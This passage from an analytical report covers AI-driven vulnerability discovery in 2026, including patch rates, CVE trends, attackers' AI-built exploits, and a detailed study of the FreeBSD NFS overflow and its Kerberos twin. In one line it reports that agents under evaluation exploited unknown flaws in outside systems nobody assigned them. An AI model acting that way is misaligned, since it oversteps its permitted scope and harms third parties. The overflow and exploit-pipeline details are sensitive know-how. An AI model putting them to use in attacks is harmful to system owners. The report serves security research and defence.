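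CVE records give another total. VulnCheck attributes 442 to Anthropic, while Anthropic lists 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some findings have both a CVE record and an advisory, and one FreeBSD finding that combines two flaws has two CVE records. Some projects fix flaws without publishing anything. The total also depends on what counts as credit. In April, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and only one named Project Glasswing. None of these public totals fully covers the flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own software.

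Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had not answered a request for comment before publication. But in May the company had given three reasons for its low number of patches: many deadlines had not yet passed, some projects fix flaws without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that outsiders still had to take the company's numbers on trust. Outsiders have since been able to check some of those numbers using the ledger, but most entries still don't identify the project or the flaw.

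A low share of fixes doesn't show that the reports are false. Lbath and colleagues compare several programmes, some of them older than language-model agents:

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
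| Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Syzbot is an automatic system that fuzzes the Linux kernel and reports the failures it triggers. Developers fixed only about a quarter of its reports within 90 days, even though the reports are backed by evidence. Project Zero and Big Sleep send far fewer reports and choose them carefully. A high share of OSS-Fuzz's reports are fixed despite their volume, probably because projects have made it part of their routine. The programmes also differ in their targets, the severity of their findings and the time maintainers have had, so the table can't isolate the effect of careful selection.

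Owners who search their own code can fix flaws much faster. According to Anthropic, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after its scanning tool, Claude Security, launched.

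## Have attackers used such discoveries, and what do public records show?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from companies and researchers who ran the models themselves. Attackers rarely publish their results, so what is known about them comes from public catalogues of flaws and attacks, and from tools that investigators recover. The number of disclosed flaws rose enormously in 2026, but there was no clear change in how soon attacks followed. Investigators have recovered at least one exploit that a model apparently helped to build for a previously unknown flaw, but most documented attacks involving models used known flaws.

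### A flood of records

Lbath and colleagues measured the changes in the public CVE list up to the end of October 2026:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share with a severity of Critical or High | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old | baseline | 6 to 11 times the baseline (July to October) |
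| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (to October) |

The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Counts rose for every class of flaw, but six of the organizations that issue records accounted for two thirds of the rise: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Part of the rise may come from more thorough cataloguing. VulnCheck says in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that it scaled up its issuing of records in the first half of the year.

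In 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many vulnerability records for their own software as they had a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from third parties, such as bug bounty programmes, grew only by a factor of 1.6 in 2026. Because vendors had access to their own code all along, Lbath and colleagues suggest that the owners of code have gained the most from language models so far.

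In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4 to 2.8% of records named an AI system as the finder. These figures are a lower bound because just 43% of the year's records name any finder, and few mention the tool the finder used. Lbath and colleagues counted a record if its credit named a language-model system or the organization operating it, or if a lab or vendor had listed the flaw among its discoveries. This method should catch the flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL, but it misses those that freelance researchers find with a public model and report under their own names. Nobody knows how common such cases are, so the records can't show how much of the rise is due to language models.

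The growth in severity is also hard to attribute. With the mix of issuers held at that of 2025, the share of records rated High or Critical (at least 7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale) was already rising, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. It reached 57% in July to October 2026. Records that name an AI finder were about as severe as other records from the same issuers.

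Much of the increase in reports of old flaws follows the general rise in reports. By October the CVE list was growing at more than four times its average rate for 2025, so reports of old flaws would have quadrupled even if their share had stayed the same. But their share also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points among records where the age of the code is known. The age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, there was no sign that old flaws were running out, though some practitioners expect the surge to end once agents have searched existing code.

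The jump in first-time finders came after their share of credits had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. It fits the idea that models let people without a track record find flaws. But a first-time finder is any name not credited in earlier records back to 2018, so an experienced researcher using a new name would also count.

### Time to fix and time to attack

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Chrome's developers fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 44 in 2025. They took only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI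 as the finder.

These medians include only fixed flaws, so they leave out the many bulk reports that open-source maintainers have not yet dealt with. None of the sampled Zero Day Initiative advisories credits an AI system. The sample therefore shows that vendors kept up their usual pace on other reports while total disclosures grew.

Lbath and colleagues measured the time to attack using a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the yearly median delay was 2 to 5 days from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, slightly later than the 1 to 2 days seen from 2020 to 2025.

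Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a much larger change. In 2018 and 2019, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after its patch. By 2023 the average was 5 days, and for 2025 Mandiant estimates that attacks began about 7 days before the patch. But most of this change happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

In VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws, the median time from a CVE record to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, and about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days, in line with the two previous years. Because the number of early attacks barely changed, the shorter median seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers first exploited months after publication. VulnCheck's medians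 are much longer than those from CISA's catalogue because its list includes flaws that were already years old when attackers first used them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reports a clearer effect. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, cites Google's count of 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Google counts only flaws that attackers used before a public patch, and a single month is limited evidence. The increase need not contradict Lbath and colleagues, because the number of attacks can grow without each attack coming sooner. Their CISA figures for 2026 also stop with records published in mid-July, too early to show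 a change in August.

Lbath and colleagues leave open two explanations for the steady times. Defenders may have absorbed more flaws, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet be using models at scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't capture. The second explanation is hard to rule out because an attack enters a catalogue only after someone notices it. A 2012 study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. If attackers began using flaws found by models in the summer of 2026, some of the evidence may not surface until well into 2027.

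### An unknown flaw in criminal hands

In May 2026 Google's analysts announced the first zero-day exploit that they believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group of criminals who were planning a mass attack on a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication by using an exception that the developer had written into the code, based on a mistaken assumption about what the tool could trust. An attacker still needed a valid password.

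The analysts inferred the use of AI from the exploit script, which contained many tutorial-like comments, the textbook layout typical of Python code written by models, and a made-up CVSS score. They had "high confidence" that a model had helped with both the discovery and the exploit, though they did not think it was Google's Gemini. The clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Discovery by a model is still plausible, because the analysts argue that models are good at noticing logic flaws of this kind, which fuzzers and static analysers tend to miss.

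Google reported the flaw to the tool's developers, who fixed it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals had also made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit.

Groups linked to China and North Korea have also used models to look for flaws. One asked Gemini to search router software for them. Others experimented with an add-on for Claude that supplies more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, which the Chinese bug bounty platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this material can steer a model towards logic flaws it might otherwise not prioritize. The analysts don't attribute any particular unknown flaw to these efforts. However, attackers who use the add-on are giving a model exploit text while it works, which a filter on training data can't prevent.

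In the 2026 incidents, agents under evaluation found and used previously unknown flaws in outside systems that nobody had assigned to them. No criminal or spy was behind these incidents.

### Attacks on known flaws

Attackers can also use flaws that agents found for defenders, once those flaws are public. VulnCheck looked at 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. One of the 14 was among the 126 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. An attacker who has read the advisory may not need a model, so these cases are weak evidence that attackers use AI themselves.

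Google's analysts found better evidence on a server that attackers had left exposed. It held a framework called exploit_agent, which Riley (2026) describes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identifies the likely flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it without waiting for a person. Brumley and colleagues automated part of this process in 2008, but they still chose the targets and checked the results themselves.

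The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger here than in the May case, because investigators had the framework, which was connected to several language models. Markovic adds that a comment in a configuration file labelled the keys to those models as being for "auto-exploitation". The server also held data stolen from victims, though the more ordinary attack scripts stored beside the framework could have collected some of it. Two months earlier, Google's analysts had said they had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets.

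A patch narrows the search for a flaw to a few changed lines, so Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use models on known flaws than to hunt for unknown ones. If so, the small number of documented cases involving unknown flaws may reflect attackers' priorities rather than the limits of their models.

Some incidents involve both an unknown flaw and a language model, but at different stages. In late August 2026, attackers combined two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers. The reported use of models came after both flaws were made public. Security researchers used models to produce working exploits within a day, and four days after disclosure a separate campaign was under way that eventually hit hundreds of organizations. Investigators believe its exploits were also built with models.

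Other attackers use ready-made agents intended for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such agent, ARTEX, since at least August against organizations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Markovic says these tools can find and exploit simple flaws, but for now they leave traces that make them easier to detect. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to language-model agents.

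### A flaw that attackers knew first

In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, now catalogued as CVE-2025-6965. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, writes that the flaw was "known only to threat actors" and that they were about to use it. Walker believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild.

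According to a Google spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the company's threat-intelligence analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not immediately identify the flaw. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used them with Big Sleep to isolate it. Google would not name the attackers or describe the clues, so outsiders can't tell how much the clues had narrowed the search. Google has not suggested that the attackers used a model to find the flaw.

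The flaw still counts as previously unknown, because nobody had reported it to SQLite's developers. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model can't have memorized a bug nobody knew about, but that argument doesn't strictly apply here, because the attackers knew about this one. They had good reason to keep it secret, so a description is unlikely to have reached Big Sleep's training data. The clues that Google's analysts supplied are a more likely source of outside help.

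## Were the discoveries already in the training data in another form?

A model that finds a previously undescribed flaw may still have read about the same mistake in another program. One of Anthropic's best-known discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, closely matches a flaw in related code that MIT fixed and published in 2007. If the model found the FreeBSD flaw by remembering the older one, removing exploit text from its training data might have prevented the discovery.

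### What the recall argument rules out

Carlini and colleagues conclude that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine" because a model can't recall a flaw that nobody knew about. That depends on what "genuine" means, since the argument rules out only the first of four kinds of helpful material that the training data may contain: (a) a report of this very flaw, (b) a report of the same flaw in copied code, (c) general knowledge of flaws and exploit techniques, and (d) ordinary code.

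Suppose the chat server's author copied the nickname routine from an old mail program, whose developers later added the missing length check and published an advisory. An agent that reports the flaw in the chat server may have detected that a nickname can be longer than 16 bytes, or it may have matched the routine to the advisory in its training data. Its report could be identical in both cases.

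Carlini and colleagues attribute language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". They also say that Mythos Preview used well-understood exploit techniques, even where the flaws and the combinations of techniques were new, and they point out that most human experts reuse known kinds of flaws too. This is a fair defence of the model's skill, since human researchers still get credit for their discoveries when they have studied old advisories. But the knowledge Carlini and colleagues describe belongs to (b) and (c), which a filter on exploit text would be designed to remove.

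### Room for 96 bytes

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is in the code that shares files over a network using the NFS protocol. A client can prove its identity to the file server with Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT. Each request then carries a signature, and the server has to rebuild the start of the request in memory to check the signature.

The server sets aside a 128-byte buffer. It first writes eight four-byte fields into the buffer, which leaves 96 bytes. It then copies in the client's credential, a block of data whose length the client chooses. An earlier function rejects credentials longer than 400 bytes, but nothing checks that the credential fits into the remaining 96. A client that sends a 400-byte credential therefore overwrites the next 304 bytes of memory.

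FreeBSD (2026) states in its advisory that a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating, but the advisory's impact section attributes control of the machine to "an authenticated user". GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) likewise gives a severity score of 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker already has some access. Without that assumption, the score would be 9.8. In *rpcsec_gss*, the code change that fixed the flaw, Johnston (2026) writes that an unauthenticated user could take control. Anthropic agrees, so the word "authenticated" in the advisory looks like a slip.

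The flaw affects only kernels that have loaded an optional module for Kerberos support. Carlini's private report to FreeBSD mentions this condition, but Anthropic's public account leaves it out and describes a flaw that lets anyone take over "a machine running NFS".

The exploit was easier than most kernel attacks because two common defences were missing. Compilers can place a secret value after a buffer and check it before the function returns, which catches most simple overruns. FreeBSD's compiler settings added that value only to functions with arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at a fixed position in memory, so an attacker knows in advance where all the code is.

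Mythos Preview still had to assemble the attack from fragments of the kernel's own code. The assembled version took more than 1,000 bytes and the overflow offered only about 200, so it spread the preparation over several messages. It also needed facts about the server that an outsider wouldn't normally know, and found that another feature would disclose them if it was switched on. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw and the exploit relatively straightforward. They add that anyone who had only read the source might have assumed that the usual defence blocked the attack.

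### The same mistake in Kerberos

On September 4, 2007, MIT (2007) published an advisory for CVE-2007-3999, a flaw in a library that comes with its Kerberos software. The two flaws match in nearly every detail:

| | MIT's library, fixed in 2007 | FreeBSD's kernel, fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the buffer | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Fields written first | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Longest credential accepted | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
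| Needs a valid login | No | No |
| What an attacker could control | The Kerberos administration server | The whole operating system |
| Longest credential after the fix | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |

The two fixes use different code to reject the same credential lengths. MIT's rounds the length up to a multiple of four, adds 32 and rejects the request if the total exceeds 128. FreeBSD's rejects any length greater than 128 − 32, or 96. Because 96 is a multiple of four, MIT's rounding doesn't change which lengths it rejects.

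The buffers in the two programs have the same size and the same name, and the comments beside them, about reconstructing a header for signing, are almost identical. The matching sizes alone could be a coincidence, since both programs implement the same protocol.

FreeBSD's code history explains the resemblance. FreeBSD's *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, the record of the original import, describes the code as based on "an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes. Some of the code's files carry Michigan copyright notices from 2000. The *History log of /freebsd/include/rpc/rpcsec_gss.h* dates the import to August 6, 2008, eleven months after MIT's fix. On November 3, Rabson's *svn commit* (2008) added a version of the code to the kernel. The same change corrected several other mistakes in the library's version of the file,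 but neither version had the length check until Johnston's patch added it to both in 2026.

The security blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (flyingpenguin, 2026) argues from this history that the model's training corpus contains the 2007 fix and that its discovery "was actually just retrieval". The code histories support the post's account of where the flaw came from, but they can't show how the model found it. MIT's advisory has been on the public web since 2007, so Mythos Preview very probably trained on it or on a copy. It also trained on many other advisories, and there is no public evidence that this one contributed to the discovery.

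The original report, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* reproduces, never mentions Kerberos's earlier flaw and traces the mistake only as far back as November 2008. Its proposed fix, enlarging the buffer to fit a 400-byte credential, also differs from MIT's. A model reciting the old advisory might have been expected to recite the old patch too. But Carlini states in the report that a language model found the bug and that he wrote the email himself, so the omission and the proposed fix may both be his. He also says he feels "a bit uneasy" because somebody should have caught such a simple overflow long ago, so he evidently did not know that somebody had caught it in a different copy.

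The CVE Program's rule is to assign one identifier to all products that share vulnerable code, so the FreeBSD flaw could arguably have gone under the identifier from 2007. The flaw still counts as previously unknown by the usual test, which is whether the product's developers knew about it, because FreeBSD's developers had never heard of it. But the history of the shared code matters more for whether the flaw was already in the training data.

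### Which model found it?

FreeBSD's advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" and doesn't name a model. The blog at first suspected that Opus 4.6 had found the flaw, because Carlini and others had used that model for the more than 500 discoveries they announced in February. In that case, Anthropic would have been crediting its new model with an old model's work.

Carlini then wrote to the blog that he had used Mythos Preview, and on April 21 the blog revised its account. "Claude" in the advisory could mean either model, so the attribution depends on what Carlini and Anthropic say. According to the blog, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, and Carlini reported the flaw on March 19, so the dates are consistent with his claim.

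In a second email, Carlini explained how the search had worked. He had written a scaffold for finding flaws in Linux, changed the target to FreeBSD and started the run. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. He then gave the flaw to a second scaffold, built for exploitation, where the model wrote the attack without help. The blog's objection that most readers of "fully autonomously" would imagine less human preparation is reasonable. But its claim that a person had pointed the scaffold at the vulnerable module conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which people chose the operating system and the model found the file by scanning hundreds of kernel files over several hours.

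Opus 4.6 later exploited the flaw. *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026), by the security company Calif, describes asking Claude for an exploit on March 29, three days after the advisory. Claude delivered two that afternoon, after about four hours of working time. They used different strategies, and both worked on the first try. Carlini and colleagues respond that Opus 4.6 needed human guidance and Mythos Preview did not. Calif reports that its researcher was away from the keyboard for much of the day.

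The comparison is also uneven because Calif's Claude started from a published advisory and a patch. Mythos Preview's exploit apparently came before either existed, since Carlini attached working attacks to the report. Anthropic's public ledger is weak evidence of this, because it dates a record's fingerprint to March 20 but the record itself contains a date in May. Johnston's fix, dated March 24, is better evidence because it credits Carlini's report and already describes the flaw as one that gives an attacker control.

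MIT's advisory was more than 18 years old when the search took place, so either model could have learned from it. Establishing which model found the vulnerability therefore wouldn't show whether the finding came from recall.

### Did the model need the old advisory?

In Anthropic's favour, nobody had applied MIT's fix to FreeBSD in more than 17 years, though people who knew both codebases may have had the chance. MIT's first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, presumably because it did not account for the eight fields at the start of the buffer. Three people noticed the error and helped to correct the patch a day later. One of them worked at the University of Michigan, where FreeBSD's code came from. FreeBSD imported that code the following year without the correction.

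This history shows that the discovery was useful, but it gives little evidence of how the model made it. People struggle to track copied code across projects because no one can remember every advisory. A model that has read most of them is much better placed to notice that a flaw fixed in one project survives in another. People's long failure to find the flaw is therefore just as easy to explain if the model recognized it as a copy of a known one.

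Another reply is that MIT's advisory contains no exploit for FreeBSD. MIT had received one demonstration attack on Kerberos and believed that it wasn't circulating publicly. By December 2007, however, the security vendor SAINT Corporation had listed an exploit in *MIT Kerberos 5 RPC library RPCSEC_GSS buffer overflow* (2007), so the advisory was not the only material about attacking this code. Still, an attack on the Kerberos server would not work on FreeBSD's kernel, because the code fragments are different, they lie at different addresses, and the attacker has to reach the faulty copy by a different route. A model could have learned from the older flaw that an overflow here gives an attacker control, but it had to work out the rest from FreeBSD itself, using general techniques that are widely documented. Recall is thus a much better explanation for the discovery than for the exploit. Carlini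 made a similar distinction in his emails, presenting the exploit as the real achievement.

Other discoveries, including the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, have no known similar flaw in other code. One may still turn up, since nobody knew of one for the FreeBSD flaw until somebody compared it with Kerberos. But there are so many discoveries that it is hard to believe overlooked similar flaws explain them all. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026) describes a single audit of FreeBSD, run with Opus 4.6 in March, that produced 39 confirmed findings. The company turned three of them into attacks that took over a machine remotely.

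The best reply is that the flaw is easy to see. The source shows the buffer size, the 400-byte limit and the code that copies the credential, and a reader only has to notice that 32 + 400 is more than 128. Small open-weight models that are unlikely to have memorized an advisory from 2007 identified the flaw when researchers showed them the function. Mythos Preview may have memorized the Kerberos flaw, but it did not need to in order to find it.

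Filtering an advisory out of the training data matters only if the model depends on it, and a model can remember an advisory without depending on it. Suppose a model recognizes the nickname routine from the mail program's advisory in nine runs out of ten. If it would have found the flaw in those nine runs anyway by reading the code, deleting the advisory changes nothing. The FreeBSD case shows that finding an unknown flaw doesn't prove the model worked without exploit text. It does not show that removing the text would have prevented the discovery, and it probably wouldn't have, because the flaw is so simple.

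### Telling recall from analysis

A researcher with access to the model could test for dependence directly by altering the code and running the search again. Recall and analysis predict different results:

| Change to the test | If the model is recalling | If the model is analysing |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing length check | It still reports the flaw | It finds nothing wrong |
| Enlarge the buffer to 512 bytes | It still reports an overflow | It sees that 432 bytes fit |
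| Rename everything and delete the comments | It finds the flaw less often | It does about as well |
| Move the limit of 400 bytes to another file | It states the limit without opening the file | It looks the limit up first |
| Compare many flaws with and without published twins | It finds far more of those with twins | It finds both at similar rates, if they are equally hard |

None of these tests is perfect. Clear names and comments also help with analysis, so a model that analyses the code may do somewhat worse without them. A model can also combine recognition with analysis, by suspecting a flaw because the code looks familiar and then confirming it by arithmetic.

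An agent's working log also provides evidence. Wrong guesses, failed tests and revised hypotheses suggest analysis. Naming an old flaw before reading the relevant code suggests recall. Copied errors are especially strong evidence of recall. For example, a model that described the overflow using the name of Kerberos's function, which FreeBSD's version doesn't share, would have revealed its source. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence of analysis, because a model can use something it remembers without writing it down.

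Apparent recall has been documented once. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs published by other people, including one on CVE-2024-1086. If those runs were cut off from the internet, as the searches for unknown flaws were, the model must have remembered the walkthroughs from training. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat results on known flaws as supplementary evidence.

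They also concede that the model may have drawn on earlier knowledge for the two Linux exploits they describe at length. They doubt it, because the model's exploits for previously unknown flaws were about equally sophisticated. Outsiders could not check that comparison at the time.

The walkthroughs show that Mythos Preview uses exploit text about a particular flaw when such text is available, and that its output sometimes mentions this. If the log of its FreeBSD search didn't mention Kerberos, that would therefore be mild evidence against recall. But the ledger contains only Carlini's email, not the log.

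### Tests with known and transplanted flaws

Other researchers have tried to separate memory from ability by testing agents on flaws whose history they knew. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when its prompt included the CVE description, and one (7%) when it did not.

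Memorized training data explains little of the agent's success at exploiting the flaws. Eleven of them became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those. The prompt contained the information that mattered. The agent could also search the web, so it may have found attacks that others had published.

GPT-4 scored 87% with a description of the flaw and 7% without one, and in 2024 many readers concluded that language models could use a report of a flaw but could hardly find one. That was a fair description of GPT-4, but the agents of 2026 find flaws when the prompt does little more than ask for one. The experiment is still a reason to be careful with scores on known flaws, because a one-sentence description can affect them more than anything the model learned in training.

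CyberGym, which uses a much larger set of known flaws, found no strong difference in success between flaws that became public before a model's training cutoff and those that became public afterwards. If models mostly recited what they had read, they should have done much worse on the later flaws.

The comparison could still miss a smaller effect. CyberGym gives the agent a description of each flaw, and Lee and colleagues point out that such descriptions can name the vulnerable function. Remembering an advisory would help most in locating a flaw, so the test is weak at detecting that help when the agent has already been told where to look. The later flaws are also a small part of the total. If there were 75 of them and a model solved nine (12%), chance alone could easily have made that six (8%) or twelve (16%). A flaw that became public after the cutoff can also closely resemble an older one.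 The FreeBSD flaw, for example, would count as a later flaw in such a test.

Work on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce known flaws in browsers and the Linux kernel, uncovered three flaws that were not part of it. Two were previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one of which let an attacker escape the engine's sandbox and earned a $20,000 bounty. The third, in Firefox's engine, had already been reported. No report of the two Chrome flaws existed, so none could have been in the training data. But the benchmark is built from reports of other flaws in the same engines, so related exploit text was readily available.

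ZeroDayBench, a 2026 benchmark, moves 22 serious published flaws into different programs and tests whether agents can find and patch them. It concludes that the models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, could not yet do this reliably on their own. Those models are older than Mythos Preview, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

Moving a flaw to a new program prevents a model from reciting its location, because no advisory describes it there. But the flaw keeps its original pattern, which the original advisory may describe in detail. A model that solves such a task may have analysed the new program, or it may have recognized an old mistake in an unfamiliar setting, which is what Anthropic's critics suspect happened with FreeBSD. To rule out recognition, the developers would have to invent flaws that resemble no published one, or test a model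 that was not trained on the original advisories.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find exploit text during a run, whether or not that text was in its training data. The most common source is the history of the project it is searching. Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores every earlier version and a message explaining each change. To test an agent on a known flaw, a researcher goes back to the last version before the fix. If the researcher copies the whole repository, the copy often includes later versions, and the agent can read the fix. Supplying only the old version's files, without the history, prevents this.

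A project's change history can't contain the fix for an unknown flaw, but it may describe similar flaws that the project has already repaired. Big Sleep's search of SQLite deliberately used such a change as the starting point for variant analysis. An agent that explores the history on its own can do the same without anyone planning it.

An agent with web access can also look up advisories, or download the newest version of a program and compare it with the one it was given. It may then report a recently fixed flaw as its own discovery. Even an agent without a web browser can find the fix this way if it is allowed to install software packages, because the newest package may contain it.

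Cutting off internet access closes these routes, but the agent can still read whatever is in the project's files. Projects keep change logs, lists of past vulnerabilities and tests that check whether an old flaw has returned. A large project may also contain two copies of the same routine, only one of them corrected. For example, if the chat server included a newer version of the mail program, an agent could compare the two nickname routines and see which line was missing.

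Anthropic ran the FreeBSD search in the same kind of isolated container as its other searches, so Mythos Preview could not have looked up MIT's advisory on the web. If it used the advisory at all, the information must have come from its training data or from a trace in FreeBSD's own files.

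## How much ability remains when security material is kept out of training?

If models find flaws mainly by recalling their training data, a model trained without security material should find far fewer. No leading AI company has announced such a model. The nearest substitutes are a few Anthropic models that had no targeted training in security, and much smaller models whose security knowledge researchers filtered out or erased.

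### Three interventions

Besides filtering and unlearning, a developer can limit a model's security ability by leaving security tasks out of the training that follows pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in its training corpus. Afterward, the developer gives it tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed.

| Intervention | What the developer does | What the model still has |
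|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes advisories, write-ups and attack code before pretraining | Ordinary code and programming knowledge |
| Withholding targeted training | Leaves security tasks out of the later stage | Everything it read in pretraining, including exploit text |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model to lose its security knowledge | Whatever the unlearning missed or only hid |

Suppose three developers don't want their models to attack the chat server. The first deletes every document about buffer-overflow attacks from the training data, but its model still reads thousands of programs that check a length before copying. The second keeps those documents, so its model knows how the attacks work, but never gives it a flawed server to practice on. The third trains its finished model until it answers questions about buffer overflows no better than chance. This training may have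 removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from using it.

Keeping security tasks out of training is easy to confuse with keeping out security text. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. A model that was never trained on such tasks may still have been trained on security advisories from the web.

### Opus against Mythos

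Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a slightly weaker claim, that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on them. That would allow for some security exercises among the ordinary coding tasks.

The Opus 5 card describes the pretraining data as public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. Anthropic removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers, but the card doesn't mention filtering out security documents, so Opus 5 was presumably trained on a great deal of exploit text.

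The obvious comparison is with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 has almost the same description of the pretraining data. Neither that description nor the introduction to the security tests says whether Mythos 5 trained on cyber tasks.

Anthropic ran all the following tests with its safeguards off:

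| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash | – | 38.5% or 61.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: control-flow hijacks | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: register control or better | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average abilities shown, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
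| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

(Mythos Preview's Firefox score comes from a later run than the 72% that Anthropic first published.)

The OSS-Fuzz test, named after Google's fuzzing service, repeats an earlier Anthropic test that used 7,000 entry points, this time with a harder selection of about 830 from 228 projects. It is the only test in the table that measures finding and exploiting vulnerabilities together. As in the earlier test, the highest of the five grades is for a complete hijack of the program.

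Opus 5 caused at least a crash on 79.4% of the targets and Mythos 5 on 80.0%, a difference of about five targets. But Opus 5 hijacked 4 programs, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits.

Both halves of that conclusion need some caution. Anthropic chose entry points for which it already knew of crashing inputs, so these programs are much easier to crash than ordinary ones. The three best models all score between 76% and 80% and may be running out of flaws they can reach, in which case the test could not show which of them searches best. The exploit comparison is based on only 17 hijacks. If both models had the same chance of success, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in twenty.

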